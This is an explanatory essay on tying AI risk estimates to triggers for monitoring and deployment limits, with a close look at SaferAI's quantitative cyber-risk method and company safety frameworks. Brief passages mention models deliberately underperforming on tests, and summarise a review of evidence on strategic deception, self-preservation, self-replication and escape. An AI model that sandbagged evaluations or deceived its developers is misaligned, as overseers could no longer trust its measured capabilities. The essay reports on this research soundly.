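# Linking AI risk estimates to action: triggers for monitoring, deployment restrictions and mitigations

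## What does it mean to tie a risk estimate to an action?

A risk estimate for an AI system states how likely the system is to contribute to a given harm and how severe that harm would be. A trigger rule specifies in advance what people will do in response to the estimate. For example, a simple rule might require a developer to give only vetted users access to a new model if the estimated chance that it enables a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion within the next year exceeds 1 in 1,000. The restriction would stay in place until added safeguards brought the estimate below 1 in 1,000. These figures are only illustrative.

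Rules of this kind mostly concern frontier AI, the usual term in policy documents for the most capable general-purpose models. These models write software, find security flaws and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities help both a bank's engineers and a criminal gang, which raises the question of who should get access and when.

### The parts of the rule

The attack costing more than $1 billion is the harm scenario, which specifies who does what to whom and how bad the result must be to count. It needs this much detail because a probability can be assigned to a specific event but not to "cyber risk" in general. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between a source of risk and the harm it can lead to. A model's skill at finding software flaws is a source of risk, but it leads to harm only if somebody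 uses it against a target whose defences fail. The severity threshold also needs a source, such as California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI that uses $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths in its definition of catastrophic risk.

The estimate is the probability someone assigns to the scenario over a stated period. The period matters because a steady chance of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 1 in 100 over a decade.

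The threshold is the level at which the rule takes effect. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 166 experts' views, defines it as a predefined point above which further mitigations become necessary. Choosing a threshold of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000 expresses a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a company, regulator or society has decided to accept, which no calculation can determine. At a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, participants warned that a precise-looking probability can hide how much of a threshold is value judgement (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

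The action in the example is a limit on access. The developer could instead watch usage more closely, add safeguards, delay the release or stop development. Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted companies to disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else a company should do.

Somebody also has to declare that the estimate has passed the threshold, and in practice that is usually the developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that no established mechanism exists for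 validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

The rule ends with the condition for lifting the restriction. That condition has to refer to the chance of an attack after general release, with the new safeguards working. Restricting a model to vetted users itself lowers the chance of an attack, so if the developer re-estimates the chance with the restriction in place, the figure may drop below 1 in 1,000 at once. The developer would then lift the restriction, and the chance would go straight back up.

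### Likelihood, severity and the baseline

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Over a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion and a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 million both give an expected loss of $1 million, but few people would treat them alike, especially if the victim could not recover from the larger loss. The example rule avoids this problem by fixing the severity first and then limiting the probability.

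We still need to decide what to compare the probability with. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that analysts estimate the yearly chance of the billion-dollar attack in three situations.

| Situation | Chance of the attack in a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not exist | 20 in 10,000 | none |
| General release without safeguards | 60 in 10,000 | 40 in 10,000 |
| General release with safeguards | 25 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

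The middle column shows absolute risk, the total chance of the attack from all causes. The right-hand column shows marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Here it is 25 in 10,000 in absolute terms, of which the model adds 5.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 equals 10 in 10,000. If it applies to marginal risk, it permits general release with safeguards, which adds 5 in 10,000. A limit on absolute risk would forbid that release and even the release of a harmless model, because the risk without the model is already 20 in 10,000. The word "enables" in the opening rule suggests that the limit applies to marginal risk, but a real rule should state this explicitly.

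A weakness of marginal risk is that its baseline can move. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI organisations now rely on marginal risk but use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. If ten developers release models one after another, and each adds 5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the attack left by the previous release, every model passes. But the chance climbs from 20 to 70 in 10,000, which is worse than if the first model had been released without safeguards. The paper calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A baseline fixed at a past date would prevent it, but becomes harder to maintain over time. Jackson and colleagues point out that as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal operations, analysts lose track of what attackers could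 have done without it.

### What the threshold can measure

The opening rule sets its limit on risk, but most rules for AI use a stand-in that is easier to observe.

A training-compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Outsiders can verify the count fairly easily, but it is a rough proxy for risk, and experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

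A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must have further safeguards. One example is OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Developers can test for such abilities directly, but the tests don't measure who would use the model or how well the targets would defend themselves.

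A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe one in US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This kind of threshold comes closest to what people care about, but it requires a risk estimate, and reliable methods for producing one are lacking for AI.

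A developer can combine several of these thresholds. For example, compute could decide which models get a close look, and test results could decide which of those need stronger safeguards. The survey's participants generally favoured using several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. Not all writers use the terms as defined above. Schuett and colleagues count the matching safeguards as part of a capability threshold, while other writers mean the ability alone. "Red line" usually refers to an ability that no safeguard would make acceptable, though that term has no agreed definition either.

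OpenAI applied a capability trigger in August 2026, after preliminary tests left it unable to rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Compared with the opening rule, this one has a threshold, an action and a decision-maker, but no probability of an attack, which OpenAI did not need in order to act.

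### Why the rule comes before the result

Suppose a company receives a risk estimate of 1.3 in 1,000 a week before it plans to launch a model. Without a rule, its decision-makers have to debate both whether the estimate is right and whether 1.3 in 1,000 is too much. It is a bad time to debate the second question, because the company has already paid for the model, a competitor may be about to release its own, and almost any level of risk can look tolerable to someone who needs it to be. A rule written a year earlier, before anyone knew whether the model would exceed the limit, would have already settled how much risk is too much.

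Setting the standard in advance also has practical uses. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer that knows what it will need at a given level can start before it gets there. Outsiders can also compare what a company did with what it promised, which they cannot do if the standard and the decision appear together. Bengio and colleagues use the term "if-then commitments" for promises that a developer will take certain measures if tests show that a model has a certain ability.

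Even when a rule is fixed in advance, a company under pressure can lower its risk estimate instead of changing the threshold. Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues warned that companies may understate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. A company can also rewrite a voluntary rule. In August 2026, OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical level, just as its models were nearing or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The revision was not necessarily an attempt to evade those thresholds, as much of the document dated back to 2023. But a rule constrains a company less than its wording suggests if the company can change it at the moment it applies.

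### From reactor safety to the Seoul commitments

The practice of setting numerical limits on risk developed in industries where a single accident can kill many people. Jackson and colleagues trace quantified risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, such as a burst pipe or a safety system that does not start. They estimated the probability of each event and used a logical diagram to combine these into a probability for the whole failure. Regulators could then set limits to compare such estimates with, and they did so in nuclear power and aviation.

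AI does not fit this template neatly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings and has a short record of incidents. Some participants at the Paris workshop challenged this comparison, noting that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

Governments brought the idea to frontier AI at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK and South Korea announced there that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its own policy on severe risks, before the next summit in France. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which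 severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model met or exceeded them. The companies would develop and deploy a model further only if they judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Most parts of a trigger rule appear in that text. The company is the decision-maker, since the residual risk that counts is the risk it assesses. The commitments also let the company choose the measure, so it could base a threshold on model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached the threshold. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen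 work on severe AI risks*. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that by January 2026 nobody had published an authoritative set that everyone accepted.

Most companies wrote their triggers in terms of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High level as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, without stating how likely the harm would have to be. Of the twelve company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, those of xAI and the start-up Magic contain numbers, but these are scores on capability tests. Cohere's rates the likelihood and severity of harm in words, from low to very high. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. That criterion is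 more closely tied to harm, but it is not a probability. Bengio and colleagues conclude that explicit quantitative risk thresholds, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, are typically missing.

The omission matters most when a developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a filter removes nine-tenths of the risk that a model adds. If the model would otherwise add 40 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the billion-dollar attack, the filter reduces this to 4, and the opening rule allows general release. If the model would add 400, the filter leaves 40 and the restriction stays. Both models could exceed the same capability threshold, with the same test scores and the same filter, so a rule based only on capability would treat them identically. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate these probabilities well enough to tell 40 from 400.

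## How are the probabilities estimated, and how reliable are they?

Analysts estimate the yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI-assisted attack by breaking the event into smaller quantities, because there are hardly any recorded cases to count. They use data for the quantities where they have it and ask specialists to estimate the rest. SaferAI, a research organisation, published a detailed procedure for making such estimates in December 2025, along with a study that applied it to cyberattacks.

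### SaferAI's six steps

The procedure starts with choosing scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe each scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are common, realistic and likely to change if attackers use AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million in funding attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

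The second step splits the risk into four factors: how many gangs try this attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. In a made-up example, if 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success does $250,000 of damage, the expected damage is $25 million a year.

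The probability of success is hard to estimate as a whole, so the analysts split it again into the stages of the attack, such as getting into the network, moving between machines and encrypting the files. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. The gang has to succeed at every stage, and experts estimate the probability of each one assuming the previous one worked. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

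In the third step, the analysts estimate all these factors for attackers who get no real help from AI. They draw on incident statistics, industry and police reports, and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the team altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one expert, who disputed all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one expert and three altered numbers. The data are also poor, because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and many victims don't disclose successful ones.

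The analysts then needed a key risk indicator, a measurable signal that stands in for the level of risk. They chose two benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks for AI models. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although the phishing scenarios depend on it.

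The fifth step connects the benchmarks to the factors. Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate how likely a gang with full access to a model would be to complete a given stage of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their answers in a workshop and estimate again. Of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached, nine took part. The small-company ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each of them, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. According to SaferAI's own summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different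 cybersecurity specialists.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected annual damage. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time is sensible because someone who thinks AI helps criminals a lot at one stage probably thinks so at the next. The factors are arranged in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses the same technique.

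Modest changes in the factors can have a large combined effect. If AI raised the made-up figures to 120 gangs, 25 attempts each, a 7% success rate and $300,000 per success, no factor would increase by more than 40%, but the expected damage would rise from $25 million to $63 million.

A developer can run the two benchmarks on each new model and look up the corresponding risk in the experts' existing estimates, without the experts having to meet again. This works until a model solves all the tasks, after which the benchmarks can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one.

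The opening rule limits the chance of an attack costing more than $1 billion, whereas SaferAI's procedure estimates the expected yearly damage from a whole class of attacks. Even a perfect run of the procedure would therefore not quite give the number the rule needs. The spread of the distribution shows how unsure the experts are about this average, not how much the damage varies from year to year. The same average could come from many small frauds or from one rare disaster, and the rule is only about the disaster. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of damage exceeding a given amount, and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

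### What the cyber study found

The study compared attackers without AI to attackers with unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025. Expected damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims.

Murray and colleagues also considered a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimated damage rose again, and so did the uncertainty, as one would expect when people estimate the effects of abilities they have never seen.

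In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the success rate or the damage. More attempts per attacker were never the largest cause of the increases. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the analysts also found that gaining higher privileges on a machine is a bigger obstacle for attackers without AI than moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines is the bigger obstacle, which might matter to a company deciding what to defend.

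Expected damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-level state attackers. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall looks like an artefact, because some estimates without AI had a lopsided range in which a few very high values pulled up the average. When estimating with AI, the simulated experts often gave a narrower, more symmetrical range, which lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

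Both human and simulated experts estimated the small-company ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. For example, the humans might estimate that a model adds 400 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack where the simulated experts estimate 40.

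The human experts had trouble judging their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert also gave the same estimates for one factor at every level of AI ability, which suggests either a firm belief that AI makes no difference to that factor or some fatigue.

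The estimates are higher because the study assumes that attackers get past all the model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their defences in response to AI. The opening rule concerns residual risk, so a developer would need to multiply the estimates by the probability that attackers get past the safeguards.

### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precision. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues quote the formula that they suggest for likelihood:

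P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks. If it can, there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody uses it for a major attack within the year, and a 1 in 5 chance that such an attack costs more than $1 billion. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 4 in 1,000 chance of an attack that costly within the year.

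This is the chance of an attack that uses the model. It may be higher than the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds, because some of the attackers would have succeeded without it. SaferAI estimates the risk without AI for this reason. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues is meant to estimate absolute risk.

The assessor has to defend only the band in which a probability falls, not an exact figure such as 40 in 10,000. Each band spans roughly a factor of ten, so the assessor might choose "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". Severity has its own bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a ten-level matrix combines likelihood and severity into one rating. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

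Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability normally rests on a long record of similar events, and no such record exists for new or very rare harms from AI. Engineers who assess a power grid can make up for having few blackouts to study by combining the known failure rates of generators, transformers and circuit breakers. But a neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates. It can also change when its developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. An estimate such as 0.4% would therefore be more precise than current knowledge justifies.

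When assessors sort probabilities into tenfold bands, estimates of 0.9 in 1,000 and 1.1 in 1,000 fall into different bands, although no assessor could tell them apart. Two risks in the same band can differ almost tenfold. A tenfold band may also be too narrow to cover the uncertainty in an estimate made by multiplying several uncertain factors.

### How error grows

Suppose each of the assessor's three factors has a 90% chance of being correct to within a factor of 3. For the 1 in 5 chance that the model has the capability, the 90% range is then 1 in 15 to 3 in 5. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe this kind of uncertainty. It is only an approximation for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but it makes the arithmetic simple.

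Multiplying the factors is the same as adding their logarithms. If the errors are independent, a high estimate for one factor will often offset a low estimate for another. The error in the sum then grows with the square root of the number of factors:

√3 × ln 3 ≈ 1.90, and e<sup>1.90</sup> ≈ 6.7

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 either way, so the estimate of 40 in 10,000 becomes a range from 6 to about 270. If all three factors are too high or too low at once, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The range is then 1.5 to 1,080 in 10,000, which runs from well below the opening rule's limit to more than a hundred times it.

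The same calculation shows what an analyst gains or loses by splitting a risk into more parts.

| Number of factors | Error in each factor | Error in the product if errors are independent | Error in the product if errors move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 times | 6.7 times | 27 times |
| 10 | 3 times | 32 times | 59,000 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times | 3.6 times | 58 times |

Multiplying ten factors gives a less accurate estimate than multiplying three if the error in each factor stays the same. People usually split a risk because narrow questions are easier to answer, and the last row shows the case where this reduces the error in each factor to 1.5. The product of ten factors is then more accurate than the product of three, but only if the errors are independent.

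Some errors in AI risk estimates are almost certainly correlated. If a developer tests a model badly, or the model deliberately underperforms in the test, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every factor that depends on them. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about this would outweigh any other parameter if analysts included it. The factors can also affect each other. For example, an attack that succeeds more often should attract more gangs, but SaferAI's models do not measure this link.

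This uncertainty affects the opening rule, which limits the added risk to 10 in 10,000. A developer might estimate that its model, with safeguards, adds 4 in 10,000. If that is the middle of a lognormal range with an error of 6.7 times, there is still about a 1 in 5 chance that the true figure is over the limit. With an error of 27 times, the chance is about 1 in 3. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to use the middle of the range.

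Errors matter less when an analyst is comparing two risks, provided they affect both estimates by the same factor. Suppose the same experts estimate one risk at 40 in 10,000 and another at 400 in 10,000, and in both cases they overrate AI's usefulness to attackers by a factor of 5. The true figures are 8 and 80, so the larger risk is still ten times the smaller one. The error remains in full when an analyst compares either estimate with a fixed limit, so an estimate may be good enough to rank risks but not to trigger a decision.

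### Harms with little or no record

Ransomware attacks happen often enough to provide statistics on their frequency. Biological attacks are much rarer, and Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent ones at least puts an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is very loose. If a type of attack has the same chance of happening every year, fifty years without one rule out only yearly chances above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

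Researchers can still ask conditional questions. The method paper cites work by Luca Righetti, who supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He estimates how much this would raise the probability of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI, takes a similar approach to worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers. GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the ability to write elite exploits widely available. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars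 a year.

GovAI's estimate comes closest of these to the form the opening rule requires, because it gives the probability of a harm of a stated size within a stated period, with and without the AI capability. Anyone applying the rule would still need the underlying figures, because the risk added by a threefold increase depends on the starting probability. A rise from 0.02% to 0.06% adds 4 in 10,000, which is within the limit, while a rise from 2% to 6% adds 400 in 10,000.

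GovAI ran the survey as a pilot in 2025, before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Such progress is less likely to make a conditional estimate outdated than a forecast of when a capability will arrive, because a conditional estimate doesn't depend on the arrival date. But somebody has to establish whether the condition now holds. GovAI's damage estimate is conditional on a quarter of moderately skilled attackers being able to use a model to write an elite exploit, which a test showing that the model can write one does not establish.

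Loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, lacks even a conditional estimate of comparable quality, and there is no level of risk without AI to start from. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and an AI system's ability to make working copies of itself. Three of its authors independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

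Uuk and colleagues concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they state that it is not a probability. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, but it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing familiar patterns in response to artificial prompts. The two studies of self-replication pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, but strict scoring could move that verdict to "highly implausible" and generous scoring could move it to "weakly plausible".

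No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world, and better research may not fix this for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape its developers would have to give it a real chance to escape. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and it does not model how the eight properties would combine to cause a loss of control. An analyst would lack both the steps and the numbers needed to use the formula above.

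Uuk and colleagues warn regulators against demanding the same standard of evidence for every type of risk. Regulators who acted only on well-supported probabilities would act on ransomware long before they acted on loss of control, regardless of which was more dangerous.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees, which are meant to exclude certain unacceptable events altogether. It recommends the same combination for AI, but current AI models offer little basis for such guarantees, because their inner workings emerge from training and are not specified by hand.

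### The case for rough numbers

The usual argument for making estimates despite this uncertainty is that a developer who releases a model has already judged the risk to be acceptable, and therefore has at least a vague estimate in mind. If the developer writes down the estimate and its assumptions, other people can check them.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* makes this argument with the example of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Before the work began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the published results, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of them in 1979. But the critics could dispute particular data and assumptions because the study had set them out. The study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on.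 The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such minor events.

SaferAI's cyber study showed a surprising apparent fall in the risk of espionage. Because the simulated experts had given ranges and reasons, the team could trace part of the fall to how they had narrowed the ranges. Nobody could have found this error if the simulated experts had only rated the risk "low".

This supports writing estimates down, but not necessarily SaferAI's way of producing them. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that it would be more accurate to describe a new model to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly how much damage it will cause. The commenter says modelling contributes much more to risk estimates for a nuclear plant. For cyberattacks, they argue, multiplying the number of attackers by their attempts, success rate and damage adds little to what an expert already knows,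 and it can miss sudden changes, such as a rush of new attackers when an attack becomes very profitable. The commenter still wants experts to explain their answers, so that others can audit them.

Comparing both types of estimate with actual losses would settle part of the dispute by showing which is more accurate, but SaferAI has not yet tested its models against incident data. Cybercrime is a good place to start because attacks are frequent. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that gangs will carry out substantially more attacks combining data theft with encryption once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to detect an increase that large, but showing that AI caused it would be harder because criminals' methods and the available AI models are changing at the same time.

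An experiment can separate these effects by comparing people who have access to AI with people who do not. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned such a study, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), on how access to AI affects offensive cyber operations by people below expert level. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before the results of such experiments come out. Accurate predictions would support the part of the risk model that links AI to attackers' performance, but not its estimates of how many people will attack or how much damage they will do.

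### Which estimates are good enough, and for what?

The estimates for ransomware against small companies are the best candidates for ranking the stages of an attack. Human experts produced them, using starting figures informed by real incidents. The same experts estimated each stage, so some of their errors cancel out when two stages are compared. A company could reasonably use the results as one reason to defend against one stage before another.

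The simulated estimates for phishing, data theft and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic, can be ranked against each other, but more tentatively. They are not comparable with the human estimates because of the tenfold gap between the two groups. Ranking the scenarios only by the proportional increase in risk would also be a mistake. Amateur phishing has the largest proportional increase, but a smaller one in a more costly crime could cause more additional damage. The estimates for espionage and for ransomware against large companies are too distorted to rank.

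None of the estimates is suitable for enforcing a limit such as 1 in 1,000. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The study's human and simulated experts can disagree by as much as the difference the rule has to detect, its models leave out safeguards, and its results are averages, whereas the rule requires the probability of an extreme loss. The historical record of biological attacks is too short to test an estimate near the limit, and the evidence review on loss of control gives no probability to compare with the limit.

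A less burdensome action can rest on a weaker estimate. Suppose a rule requires a developer to run additional tests if experts think a capability would at least double the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. GovAI's survey would be enough to trigger it, and if the experts were wrong, the developer would have lost some time and money on testing. GovAI makes a similarly modest claim, that there is a prima facie case for AI companies to test whether their models can develop such exploits.

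## Should the trigger be the estimated risk or something easier to measure?

No current estimate is accurate enough to enforce a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, but a developer can measure how many hacking tasks a model solves. A rule based on that score still depends on a risk estimate, because a limit of 60% only makes sense if models that score lower are acceptably safe. Nobody can judge that without some estimate of the harm those models would cause.

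### Two uses for a risk threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on practice in nuclear power, aviation and shipping, and describes a direct and an indirect way to use a limit on risk. In direct use, a company estimates the risk of a release and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way.

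In indirect use, the company applies the limit earlier, when it writes its capability thresholds. It builds risk models for a few important scenarios, finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and works out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Its staff then only have to compare test results with that level of ability. The US nuclear regulator similarly uses its safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

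The main argument for a risk threshold is that it directly concerns harm to society. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and neglect how likely that harm is. Those thresholds can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or defenders may be well prepared. A risk threshold also puts different harms on the same scale. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept a far higher chance of a biological attack than of an equally deadly cyberattack. Estimating both risks would reveal the mismatch too, but a threshold also obliges the company to act on the estimates. It still leaves the company free to find the cheapest safeguard that works, whereas a rule that names particular safeguards may commit it to poor ones.

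The strongest argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because no single organisation has all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. A limit also tempts companies to understate their risk. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the total. Another objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have countless effects that their makers can't foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues accept this, but reply that regulators can specify which effects count.

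They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A company could still be required to notify its board or run more tests when a risk estimate exceeds the risk threshold, but the estimate alone should not determine the decision or where the capability threshold is set. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax if it has good reasons to distrust those estimates. This advice is sensible for an honest company, but a less honest one could use it as an excuse to ignore any estimate it dislikes.

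### Has the balance changed since 2024?

The recommendation depends on capability tests being much less uncertain than risk estimates. Since 2024, analysts have got better at estimating some risks, and researchers have found more reasons to doubt the tests.

SaferAI's cyber study and GovAI's survey on worms showed that specialists can produce usable estimates for some cyberattacks. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, gives risk estimates a larger role than the 2024 paper did. It proposes using quantitative estimates wherever possible, detailed scenarios where the numbers are too uncertain, and capability levels only where scenarios fail as well. Its first candidate for quantitative limits is cybersecurity, which has established methods and incident reporting.

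Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt's wording or the test's setup can change test results. Testers may also give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its users will have.

Test scores still have the advantage of consistency. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A test with fixed tasks and a fixed procedure can come close to this, but SaferAI's human and simulated experts did not, since their estimates of the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. The 2024 recommendation therefore still holds for decisions about releasing a model. However, the indirect use of risk estimates has become practical for some cyberattacks, because a capability threshold can now be derived from existing risk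 models.

Companies have adopted part of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a common sequence in which a developer first checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold and, if so, judges whether safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Some developers also use test results as a proxy for the capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses "indicative thresholds", which are test results suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold.

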